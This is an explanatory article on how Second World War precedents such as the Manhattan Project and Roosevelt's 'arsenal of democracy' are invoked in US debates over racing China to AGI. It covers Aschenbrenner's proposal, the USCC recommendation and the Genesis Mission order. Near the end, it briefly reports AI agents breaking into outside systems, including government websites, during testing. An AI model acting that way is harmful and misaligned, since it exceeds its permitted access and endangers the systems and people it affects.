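# Second World War Analogies in the AI Race: The Manhattan Project, the Arsenal of Democracy and Wartime Mobilization

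## What the United States built in the Second World War, and how the comparison works as an argument

Second World War analogies in the AI race treat what the United States did between 1940 and 1945 as a model for its policy on artificial intelligence. American officials, companies and strategists have used them since 2023, often with China as the rival. The analogies draw on three parts of wartime history. The Manhattan Project was the secret program that designed and built the first atomic bombs. The "arsenal of democracy" was President Franklin Roosevelt's phrase for the United States as supplier of weapons to the countries fighting the Axis (Germany, Italy and Japan). Mobilization was the shift of factories, materials, labor and money to the war under government direction.

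The Manhattan Project, the arsenal of democracy and wartime mobilization differed in size, in who gave the orders and in how much the public knew. People often conflate them, since they overlapped in time and ended in the same victory. The phrase "arsenal of democracy" dates from when the United States was still at peace and meant to stay there.

### Arming others while at peace

By late 1940 Germany had overrun most of western Europe, but Britain was still fighting. Roosevelt had just won re-election after promising to keep Americans out of foreign wars. In *Radio Address Delivered by President Roosevelt From Washington, December 29, 1940*, Roosevelt (1940) presented arming Britain as the way to keep that promise. If Britain fell, he argued, the Axis would control Europe, Asia, Africa and the high seas, and the United States would have to become a permanent military power with a war economy.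 He said the British were asking for weapons, not soldiers. He concluded that sending weapons carried the least risk, and he called any talk of sending an American army to Europe a "deliberate untruth."

The rest of the broadcast concerned factories. Makers of watches, cash registers and lawn mowers were already producing fuses, shells and pistols, but Roosevelt wanted far more, and said that required giving up "business as usual." Consumer goods would have to yield wherever they competed with weapons for machines or raw materials. He told owners to stop worrying about excess factory capacity after the emergency. He also said he expected industry to run without strikes or lockouts, and pledged in return that the government would protect workers' rights and the economic well-being of all citizens. These demands accompanied the famous sentence, "We must be the great arsenal of democracy."

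Congress supplied the legal means with the Lend-Lease Act on March 11, 1941, after two months of debate. The president could have arms, food and other supplies made for any country whose defense he judged vital to that of the United States, and could then sell, lease, lend or otherwise transfer them. Repayment could be any benefit he found satisfactory. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told senators that the country was "buying our own security while we prepare." The National Archives' *Lend-Lease Act (1941)* also shows the careful limits Congress set. The president had to report to it at least every ninety days, and nothing in the act authorized the navy to escort convoys.

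According to the Library of Congress' *The Lend-Lease Act*, a supplement that the Senate passed in October 1941, while the United States was still officially neutral, brought the available aid to nearly $13 billion. In an economic history of the war, Tassava puts Lend-Lease exports for 1941 to 1945 at about $32.5 billion, of which $13.8 billion went to Britain and $9.5 billion to the Soviet Union, so the arsenal of democracy also armed a dictatorship. Tassava thinks both countries could probably have kept fighting Germany without the aid, and that it mainly enlarged their forces and let them go back on the offensive sooner.

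### The agencies and what the factories made

Roosevelt went through four mobilization bodies in under two and a half years before settling on the War Production Board. The National Archives' *Records of the War Production Board* gives the sequence:

| Body | Start | Task |
|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | August 9, 1939 | Civilian advice on plans for economic mobilization; Roosevelt abolished it that November |
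| Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense | May 29, 1940 (a revival from the First World War) | Stockpiling and delivery of critical raw materials, among other duties |
| Office of Production Management | January 7, 1941 | Policy on the production of defense materials |
| Supply Priorities Allocation Board | August 28, 1941 | Coordinating the supply and allocation of defense-related materials |
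| War Production Board | January 16, 1942 | General direction of federal war procurement and production |

Tassava attributes the weakness of the early bodies to their staffing. Business executives on loan to the government kept an eye on profits and market position, while the civil servants beside them, many from Roosevelt's New Deal programs of the 1930s, wanted the state in charge. As the two groups disagreed, the army and navy largely acted independently. Many companies also resisted converting to military work because they feared losing customers to competitors who did not convert. The carmakers converted fully only in 1942, after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war.

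The War Production Board had more authority. In January 1942, Roosevelt issued an executive order that made its chairman's decisions final and abolished the Office of Production Management. The chairman, Donald Nelson, was a former Sears, Roebuck executive. Late that year the board adopted the Controlled Materials Plan, which allocated steel, aluminum and copper to industrial users. Production of cars, civilian housing and most consumer durables stopped. But Nelson never gained control of army and navy purchasing, and in May 1943 Roosevelt created an Office of War Mobilization, which soon became the dominant body. A column on the economics site VoxEU calls the result a "quasi-command economy," which is a better term than "centrally planned," the description in the magazine American Heritage. "Centrally planned" goes too far if Tassava is right that American mobilization was markedly less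 centralized than Britain's or Germany's. Historians disagree about how much of the output was due to government direction and how much to the companies.

The size of American wartime output is not in dispute. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the history of the Army Air Forces, puts it at almost 300,000 military aircraft between July 1940 and August 1945. American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military, and more than 96,000 military planes in 1944. American Heritage reports that the country also built 86,330 tanks and 53 million deadweight tons of cargo ships in the four and a half years after Roosevelt's broadcast. Production of synthetic rubber rose from nothing in 1939 to 820,000 tons in 1945.

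Most of the production that "arsenal of democracy" now brings to mind came after the peacetime policy the phrase first described had ended. Defense spending was 1.6 percent of gross domestic product in 1940, about 5 percent in 1941 and 36 percent in 1944, by Tassava's figures. Munitions output was roughly four times its 1939 level in 1941 and thirty-eight times that level in 1943. The country that produced all this had conscription, rationing and wage ceilings, and adjusted consumption per person stayed below its 1940 level throughout the war, according to the VoxEU column.

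### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb grew out of a discovery in Berlin just before Christmas 1938, when two German chemists found that uranium atoms hit by neutrons broke roughly in half. Physicists soon saw that this might start a chain reaction and release enormous energy. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to Roosevelt that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that German physicists were working on uranium. The fear of a German bomb drove the early American work, but proved to be exaggerated. *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the Department of Energy (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), describes the government's first response as cautious, with limited money for research while nobody knew whether a bomb was possible.

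The full-scale effort began in 1942. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January and final approval in December. In between, the Army Corps of Engineers took charge and set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named for its first headquarters on Broadway in Manhattan. Brigadier General Leslie Groves commanded it.

Groves's main problem was getting enough material that could sustain a chain reaction. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, the form known as uranium-235, will do. It is chemically identical to the rest, so no chemical process can separate it. The alternative was plutonium, which a reactor makes from the common kind of uranium. No one had a proven way to produce either in quantity, so Groves paid for both at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project separated uranium by two physical methods and later added a third. At Hanford, Washington, it built three reactors to make plutonium.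 The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the bombs. The project tested the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. A year later President Harry Truman signed the law that moved the project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to construction and industrial plant, although popular memory centers on the laboratory at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, reports that Oak Ridge and Hanford took around 80 percent of the money and Los Alamos 4 percent.

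The usual figure for the total cost, $2.2 billion, covers spending to the end of 1946. Spending to the end of August 1945 was about $1.75 billion, according to monthly accounts from the official history that a reader copied out beneath *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Either way, the project went far over its estimates. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, guessed $400 million.

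These sums were small relative to the national economy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) calculates that the project took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product in its peak year. A note to the calculation dates that peak to 1946, but the monthly accounts show that it came in 1944, when spending was $939 million, compared with $281 million in 1946. The wartime aircraft program cost almost $45 billion, about twenty times as much as the bomb.

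The project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but many more people worked on it in total because turnover was very high. Among construction workers at Hanford, turnover averaged 20 percent a month. The project made more than 600,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the end of the war, or roughly one American in 250. His estimate is rough because it assumes a steady replacement rate of 17 percent a month and counts every hire as a different person.

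Hardly any of these people knew what they were making, and neither did Congress. The first money came from funds the president could spend at his discretion, because Bush thought that defending the request before an appropriations committee would ruin the secrecy. In February 1944 a few congressional leaders agreed to what amounted to a blank check. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies got deep into the project. Wellerstein points out that the secrecy also makes the modern slogan of a "new Manhattan Project" a little odd, since security officers would have silenced anyone who called publicly for the first one. Public calls for a new one, for cancer or solar power or cybersecurity, became common only after the Soviet Union fell.

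### How people argue from a past case

A historical analogy is an argument that a present case will or should resemble a past one in some respects because it already resembles it in others. It has four parts: the past case, the present case, the claimed similarities between them, and the conclusion carried over from the past case to the present one.

The most overused example is Munich. In 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in return for a promise of peace, and war followed within a year. Russia now wants part of Ukraine, and people who draw the analogy argue that a deal letting Russia have it will not bring peace either. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) observes that the two situations also differ in countless ways. For instance, Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. Calling the current situation "another Munich" assumes that these differences do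 not matter, which may be right but needs to be defended.

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) studies how American leaders decided to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. He identifies six things decision-makers use an analogy for. They use it to define the situation, judge what is at stake and find a course of action, and then to estimate whether that course will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. Much of the appeal of analogies is that one well-chosen past case can appear to settle all six at once. Khong argues that analogies influenced which options the leaders in Washington preferred, while skeptics hold that leaders decide first and then pick the history to justify their choice. In his account, the leaders took the Korean War as a reason for gradual escalation and Munich as a warning against backing down. They gave less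 weight to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, though it had happened in Vietnam itself.

Khong argues that people make such mistakes because they choose a past case that looks like the present one on the surface, then discount evidence that does not fit. Analogies also influence the public. The Strategist reports a study from early 2025 in which an appeal to a historical parallel shifted opinion toward a foreign policy action by about 7 percent.

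The standard remedy comes from two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to Donato's summary in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), officials should first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they merely presume. When somebody offers a parallel, they should list the likenesses and the differences. May advised more discussion if the list had fewer than three of each. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May's model was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy's advisers were weighing a surprise air strike. The comparison with Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against it. The same group also considered parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but dropped them.

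The Congressional Research Service made an earlier comparison of this kind, between the Manhattan Project and federal energy research, looking at funding, threat, goal and customer. Congress could match the Manhattan Project's budgets if it chose, but the two programs differed on the other three points. The threat from expensive or insecure oil was mainly economic. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell on a market, whereas the bomb had one goal and one customer. The researchers concluded that these differences might limit the usefulness of the comparison for energy policy.

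The same treatment works on a short version of an argument about AI. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, and it runs: the bomb took a crash program; AGI is like the bomb; so AGI needs a crash program. To get from the first two statements to the last, a listener has to grant several more:

1. The crash program is the reason the United States had a bomb in 1945. This is the safest of the lot, given how much of the money went into plants to make uranium and plutonium.
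2. Whatever made a crash program necessary for the bomb is also true of AGI. The bomb needed enormous factories for a product with no private buyer. A likeness in destructive power, say, would not be enough.
3. AGI is a definite thing, and its builders will know when they have it. The desert test settled that for the bomb in an instant.
4. There is a deadline, usually a rival's progress, that makes speed worth the waste. Groves could justify paying for several unproven processes at once because there was a war on.
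5. A crash program means a government program. The words only mean fast and expensive, and private money can be both.
6. The United States should want AGI as early as possible. No fact about the 1940s can establish this.

Someone who accepts that AGI is like the bomb in every respect that matters could still use the history of the bomb to argue for international control of AGI rather than for building it faster. In the Baruch Plan of June 1946, the American government itself proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activity, with power to license and inspect the rest. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

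Each of the three wartime comparisons is used to argue for a different policy. Those who invoke the Manhattan Project usually want a single state program, in which the government sets the goal, pays for the work and decides who takes part. Such a program could still involve people outside government. Wellerstein stresses that the original was a collaboration among the military, civilian agencies, industrial contractors and academic scientists, but one set of officials directed it.

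"Arsenal of democracy" now usually means mass production by private firms for a government that pays for speed and quantity. The chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and manufacturers, uses the phrase this way in *Rebooting the American Industrial Base*, a 2024 essay in American Affairs. The essay opens with American production in the Second World War, warns that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States, and calls for factories run on software, lighter regulation and defense contracts that no longer penalize efficiency. The phrase is no longer mainly about supplying other countries in order to stay out of a war, which was Roosevelt's point in 1940.

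An argument from mobilization leads to government direction of industry, with officials deciding which companies get scarce chips and electricity first, much as the War Production Board decided who got steel. This is hard to reconcile with the Palantir version, because both rely on the same factories in the same years. Anyone who credits private enterprise with the 86,330 tanks without mentioning the board that allocated the metal is assuming one explanation of why the tanks got built.

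## The case for an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project

In 2024 the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI went from a topic of discussion in San Francisco to a formal recommendation to Congress in about five months. People in Silicon Valley's AI scene had talked about it for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how to set up and secure such a program. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*.

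### Aschenbrenner's prediction

The fourth part of the series, *The Project*, is mainly a forecast. Aschenbrenner expects that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will be in charge of developing superintelligence, his word for AI much smarter than humans. He writes that leaving this to a San Francisco startup would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

He bases the forecast on Washington's tendency to react to emergencies late, but then quickly and on a large scale. In early March 2020 many officials were still dismissing Covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of gross domestic product. He sees the same pattern in the bomb program. Colleagues mocked Leo Szilard's appeals for secrecy. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and an American committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was coming. The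 full effort began only once most of the scientists believed in it.

Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to take AGI more seriously as the models improve. He also expects one or two alarming incidents, such as an AI helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs. He predicts that around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress will start asking whether the United States needs an AGI Manhattan Project.

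Aschenbrenner thinks "The Project," his name for the program, is more likely to be a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the big cloud companies than to put AI researchers on the military payroll. The Defense Department would deal with the venture roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He does not want to keep the program secret from Congress, as the Manhattan Project was, and suggests that the Senate confirm its main officials. He calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private companies may make parts of a nuclear weapon but may never possess a finished one.

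The Project would also be much bigger than the Manhattan Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would equal about $100 billion a year today. In *The Project*, he expects Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power. Spending $1 trillion in one year would be about ten times that peak share.

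### Why he thinks only the government can do it

Aschenbrenner says he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology, but working at an AI lab changed his mind about this case. His main argument is security, which he thinks would almost be enough by itself to require a government project. A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. He believes China could steal them from the labs as they are now, and that a private company probably cannot hold off a determined state alone. His remedy includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed facilities, less freedom to quit, and physical protection of the data centers by the government.

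*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further, claiming that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party). But the RAND finding supports only government help with security, which a lab could get without merging with its competitors. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model for security, because Soviet spies penetrated it deeply.

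Aschenbrenner's second reason is that the government, not a company, should command superintelligence. He expects it to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He does not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control it, and thinks that whoever ran a company that controlled it might even be able to overthrow the government. He says that the Constitution, the courts and the habit of generals refusing illegal orders have been tested for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had him back within days.

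He also values a lead over rivals, partly for safety. Competing companies will be tempted to rush, whereas a single project that is clearly ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety problems. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports come in that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions, which he compares to fighting a war. In this example, though, the pressure to hurry comes from China, so merging the American labs would not remove it.

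Aschenbrenner also argues that keeping the lead depends on putting the best scientists and every available chip into one effort, with the data centers on American soil. He would bring in allies, including Britain for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the bomb. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He cites as precedent the arrangements that spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

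Aschenbrenner expects private business to return once the danger has passed. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the military, at greater cost than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He thinks AI companies could follow a similar path, with military uses reserved for the government.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, and he concedes that a government project might be incompetent. But he also argues that if the project is inevitable, it should start early to allow time to improve security and prepare officials. That advice depends on his forecast that the project is inevitable, which a reply titled *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes. The reply argues that if AGI is "intelligence on tap," an ingredient that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and infrastructure, a government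 can protect its military secrets without controlling everyone who produces the ingredient. According to the reply, most military technology already works this way, and the atomic bomb is the exception.

### The draft order of July 2024

A month after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, were using the same name for a different plan. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) describes an executive order they were drafting, based on a copy the newspaper had seen. The order would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and required an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations." Industry-led agencies would have evaluated AI models and protected them from foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI."

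The draft had no official standing. An anonymous source told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit run by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute's spokeswoman said the draft was not its official position and was one of thousands of policy ideas it received. The Trump campaign pointed to an earlier statement that only Trump or an authorized member of his campaign could announce policy.

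The several Manhattan Projects proposed by Trump's allies had little in common with the one Aschenbrenner proposed. He wanted a single merged effort because he did not trust companies to control superintelligence or keep it safe. Trump's allies wanted several military programs, fewer rules and a larger role for the industry in checking its own models. Their draft took its urgency and military purpose from the original Manhattan Project. The Post noted that more military spending on AI would probably benefit existing Pentagon contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, whose key executives had supported Trump.

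### The commission's first recommendation

The comparison became an official proposal on November 19, 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. The report contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as especially important. The first of the ten asks Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, although they were voting on the whole document rather than on this recommendation alone.

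The commissioners asked Congress to fund a race but did not say how much money to provide, which agency would run the program or when it should finish. They also did not explain what "acquiring" would mean. The government owned the atomic bomb outright, but a government can also acquire software by buying a license, and the two arrangements would leave very different people in control.

The definition of AGI is also a problem. The commissioners describe it as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all ..." and that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that does everything about as well as a competent person meets the first standard but not the second, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. The program's managers would need to know which one Congress was paying for.

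The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority," with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others." Such contracts would let agencies commit to a company for several years, which suits large data centers. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in February 2025 that the program would have to run on contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he also describes the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program as contracts with industry. Contractors did much of the work on the bomb, but Groves decided what they would build, and the commissioners did not propose anyone in that position.

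Under the last clause, the secretary of defense was to give a "DX rating," the highest priority a defense order can have, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. The category is broad enough to include chips and servers, and perhaps the equipment that powers them.

These clauses omit most of Aschenbrenner's reasons for a state program, and neither of the two specific actions concerns the theft of model weights, safety, the chain of command or an alliance. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

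### Helberg's reasons, and an objection

Commissioner Jacob Helberg made the case to the press on the day of publication. He told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power, and added that "China is racing towards AGI." Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had only thought it likely that China would launch a formidable AGI effort at some point, whereas Helberg described the race as already under way.

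Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir. He had led a policy team at Google until 2020, and USCC's *Jacob Helberg* records that Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House, appointed him to the commission. Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg* describes him as an early investor in several fast-growing technology companies and gives his later post as Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs. A program that paid leading AI companies "and others" could well have brought Palantir business, so readers of his interviews had reason to want to know about the connection. But the connection does not explain the recommendation, because Kuiken proposed it and eleven other commissioners approved the report.

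Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, raised the more damaging objection that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in a report of roughly 800 pages. Congress was getting a proposal for a crash program without the research to justify it. The executive summary supports Ball's objection, since its account of the technology chapter covers AI chips, computing power, models and data but doesn't mention AGI. The findings there hardly suggest an emergency, either. The commissioners judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips, though they warned that China was advancing rapidly. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day.

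Two points favor the commissioners. First, the technology chapter does contain a general version of Helberg's argument. According to the abstract in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power, particularly where moving first is an advantage. Second, the commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns into a classified annex, so its members may have known more than they published.

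Kuiken did not answer Ball in the Axios interview, but he explained how he had argued for the idea inside the commission. He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, so by the time of the interview Kuiken could point to an actual surprise. His advice is obviously weak as a rule for deciding when to start a crash program, though, because someone who follows it will want the program whether the evidence shows China ahead, level or behind.

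### What became of the recommendation

Congress does not appear to have acted on the proposal. In February 2025, Axios reported that commissioners were still taking the report to lawmakers and officials while Congress was busy with a budget bill. The closest program the government has started is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program for AI in science, which came from an executive order.

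The commission seems to have moved on. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has no AGI program among its public items, though one recommendation on advanced technology competition with China is classified and may include one. The new national goal on the public list is "Quantum First" by 2030, for quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The commissioners reasoned much as Kuiken had, writing that they presumed China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes, and that it was probably hiding its most advanced work.

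The AI items on the 2025 list are mostly about chips and machines. The commissioners wanted American companies to rent China access to the most advanced chips through the cloud instead of selling them. They also proposed a factory for drones and other unmanned craft that the government would own and a contractor would run. In that respect the drone factory is closer to the Manhattan Project than their AGI program was, since the government owned the project's Hanford plant and paid the chemical company DuPont to run it.

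In November 2026 the commission published 30 new recommendations, and the summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) mentions no AGI program. On AI, the commissioners asked for independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (whose weights are free to download) for certain sensitive purposes. They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to prove that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. A change of leadership cannot explain the shift. By then Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair, as USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) shows.

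A likelier explanation is that the commission had come to see the race differently. *Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026), a research paper for the commission, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasts it with the Chinese government's idea of "general AI," which centers on raising productivity in factories and other industries. According to Luong, China's approach assumes that a country wins at AI "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration." She leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because American export controls limit its supply of chips. Either way, if she is right, a crash program to reach AGI first would pursue a goal that China is not pursuing.

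Luong's figures also weaken the case for public funding. She cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in AI capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers. A higher estimate for China is $98 billion. As a share of the economy, the four American companies were already spending more than three times what the Manhattan Project did at its peak, without any act of Congress. That leaves advocates of a state program with Aschenbrenner's arguments about security and command, which the commission omitted.

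### The comparison in Congress

Members of Congress have invoked the atomic bomb and its history for different purposes. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and he meant the bomb as a warning. The senator who opened a Senate hearing on advanced computing during the 2023–2024 Congress traced the Energy Department's computing work back to the Manhattan Project and said that America must proceed "with both ambition and caution." That history suggests that the department's laboratories are a good place for AI research, but citing it is very different from calling for a race to AGI.

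Members of both parties fear a Chinese lead. At a June 2025 hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He called that army a form of AGI and said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI." So he accepted both that AGI is dangerous and that there is a race to build it. The bill he described would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models, a much more modest step than a crash program.

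By the autumn of 2026, something like the fright Aschenbrenner had predicted was happening. AI companies disclosed new cases of their AI agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. The reaction so far has differed from what he expected. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the main debate in September was about whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to do so, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Trump, who had called the safety warnings a "hoax" earlier in the month, signed a frontier model safety accord with leading AI executives, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. The companies remained separate and privately owned. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so he may yet be right.

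## The Genesis Mission and the government's own use of the comparison

Congress did not act on the USCC's AGI program, but the Energy Department adopted the Manhattan Project comparison. In February 2025, three weeks after becoming energy secretary, Chris Wright spoke to reporters about AI outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, as Laskey reported in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*.

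### From "Manhattan Project 2" to an executive order

Four days later, Wright was at Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had separated its uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, adding that winning this race was as critical as winning the first. According to WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, he also announced that the department would promote nuclear power at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply AI. The Department of Energy's official statement, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), quotes his prediction that the United States would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance."

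The visit was for a one-day trial in which more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tested commercial AI models on research problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended, as did Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann, both of Tennessee. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* notes that both politicians sit on appropriations committees, and Fleischmann chairs the House subcommittee that funds the department.

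That spring the department posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." The writer Eric Ross later replied to the post. In July Wright posted that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project," which The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported. By then the phrase had been used for nuclear power, a software trial and the race itself. The July version is the loosest. The government ran the original Manhattan Project because it feared it was in a race. If the race is the project, every American company that trains a model is already taking part without the government having to run anything.

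Trump had meanwhile used a different wartime precedent. His *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (Trump, 2025), sent to the director of the White House science office in March 2025, lists the Manhattan Project among the triumphs of the last century, but Trump modeled it on a letter that Roosevelt sent Vannevar Bush as the war was ending. Roosevelt had asked how to apply the lessons of wartime research in peacetime, and Bush's answer became the case for federal support of basic research, much of it at universities. In July 2026, Kratsios released a report that recommended moving federal research money away from universities and toward individual scientists and "AI-ready systems," according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

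### What the order requires

On November 24, 2025, Trump created the Genesis Mission by signing Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He wrote in the order that the country needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The order does not mention matching the wartime project's secrecy, size or chain of command.

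The order also contains nothing about AGI. Its stated aim is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and the main tool is the American Science and Security Platform, which the energy secretary must build and operate. The platform is supposed to join resources that now exist separately. Federal agencies hold what the order describes as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. Supercomputers at the national laboratories and rented cloud computers would use the data to train foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks within a field. AI agents would then use the models to search through possible designs and plan experiments, and robotic laboratories would carry out some of the experiments.

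Suppose a laboratory wants a magnet that uses less of a scarce metal. A model trained on decades of materials data would suggest candidate alloys, an AI agent would pick the most promising, robots would make and test them, and the agent would use the results to choose the next batch. Researchers already do each of these steps somewhere. The order is based on the expectation that doing them on one system, with far more data, will make the cycle much faster.

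The order came with a timetable:

| Time allowed | Due date | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing resources available, including those of companies |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments and manufacturing |
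| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Report to the president on progress |

This is less urgent than it looks, because most of the tasks are lists, plans and reviews. Only the 270-day deadline concerns a working system, which the secretary has to "seek to demonstrate" if Congress has provided the money.

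The order also splits the leadership. The energy secretary runs the mission within the department, while the president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Groves, by contrast, had one product to deliver and commanded the organization that made it.

The secretary must write standard agreements for working with partner companies, including rules on who owns and may sell inventions made under the mission, and must vet anyone who gets access to the platform. The plan to combine government data with private supercomputers raised a security concern because some of the data bears on national security. Beaumont (2025) reported that officials promised controls to protect such information.

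### The first year

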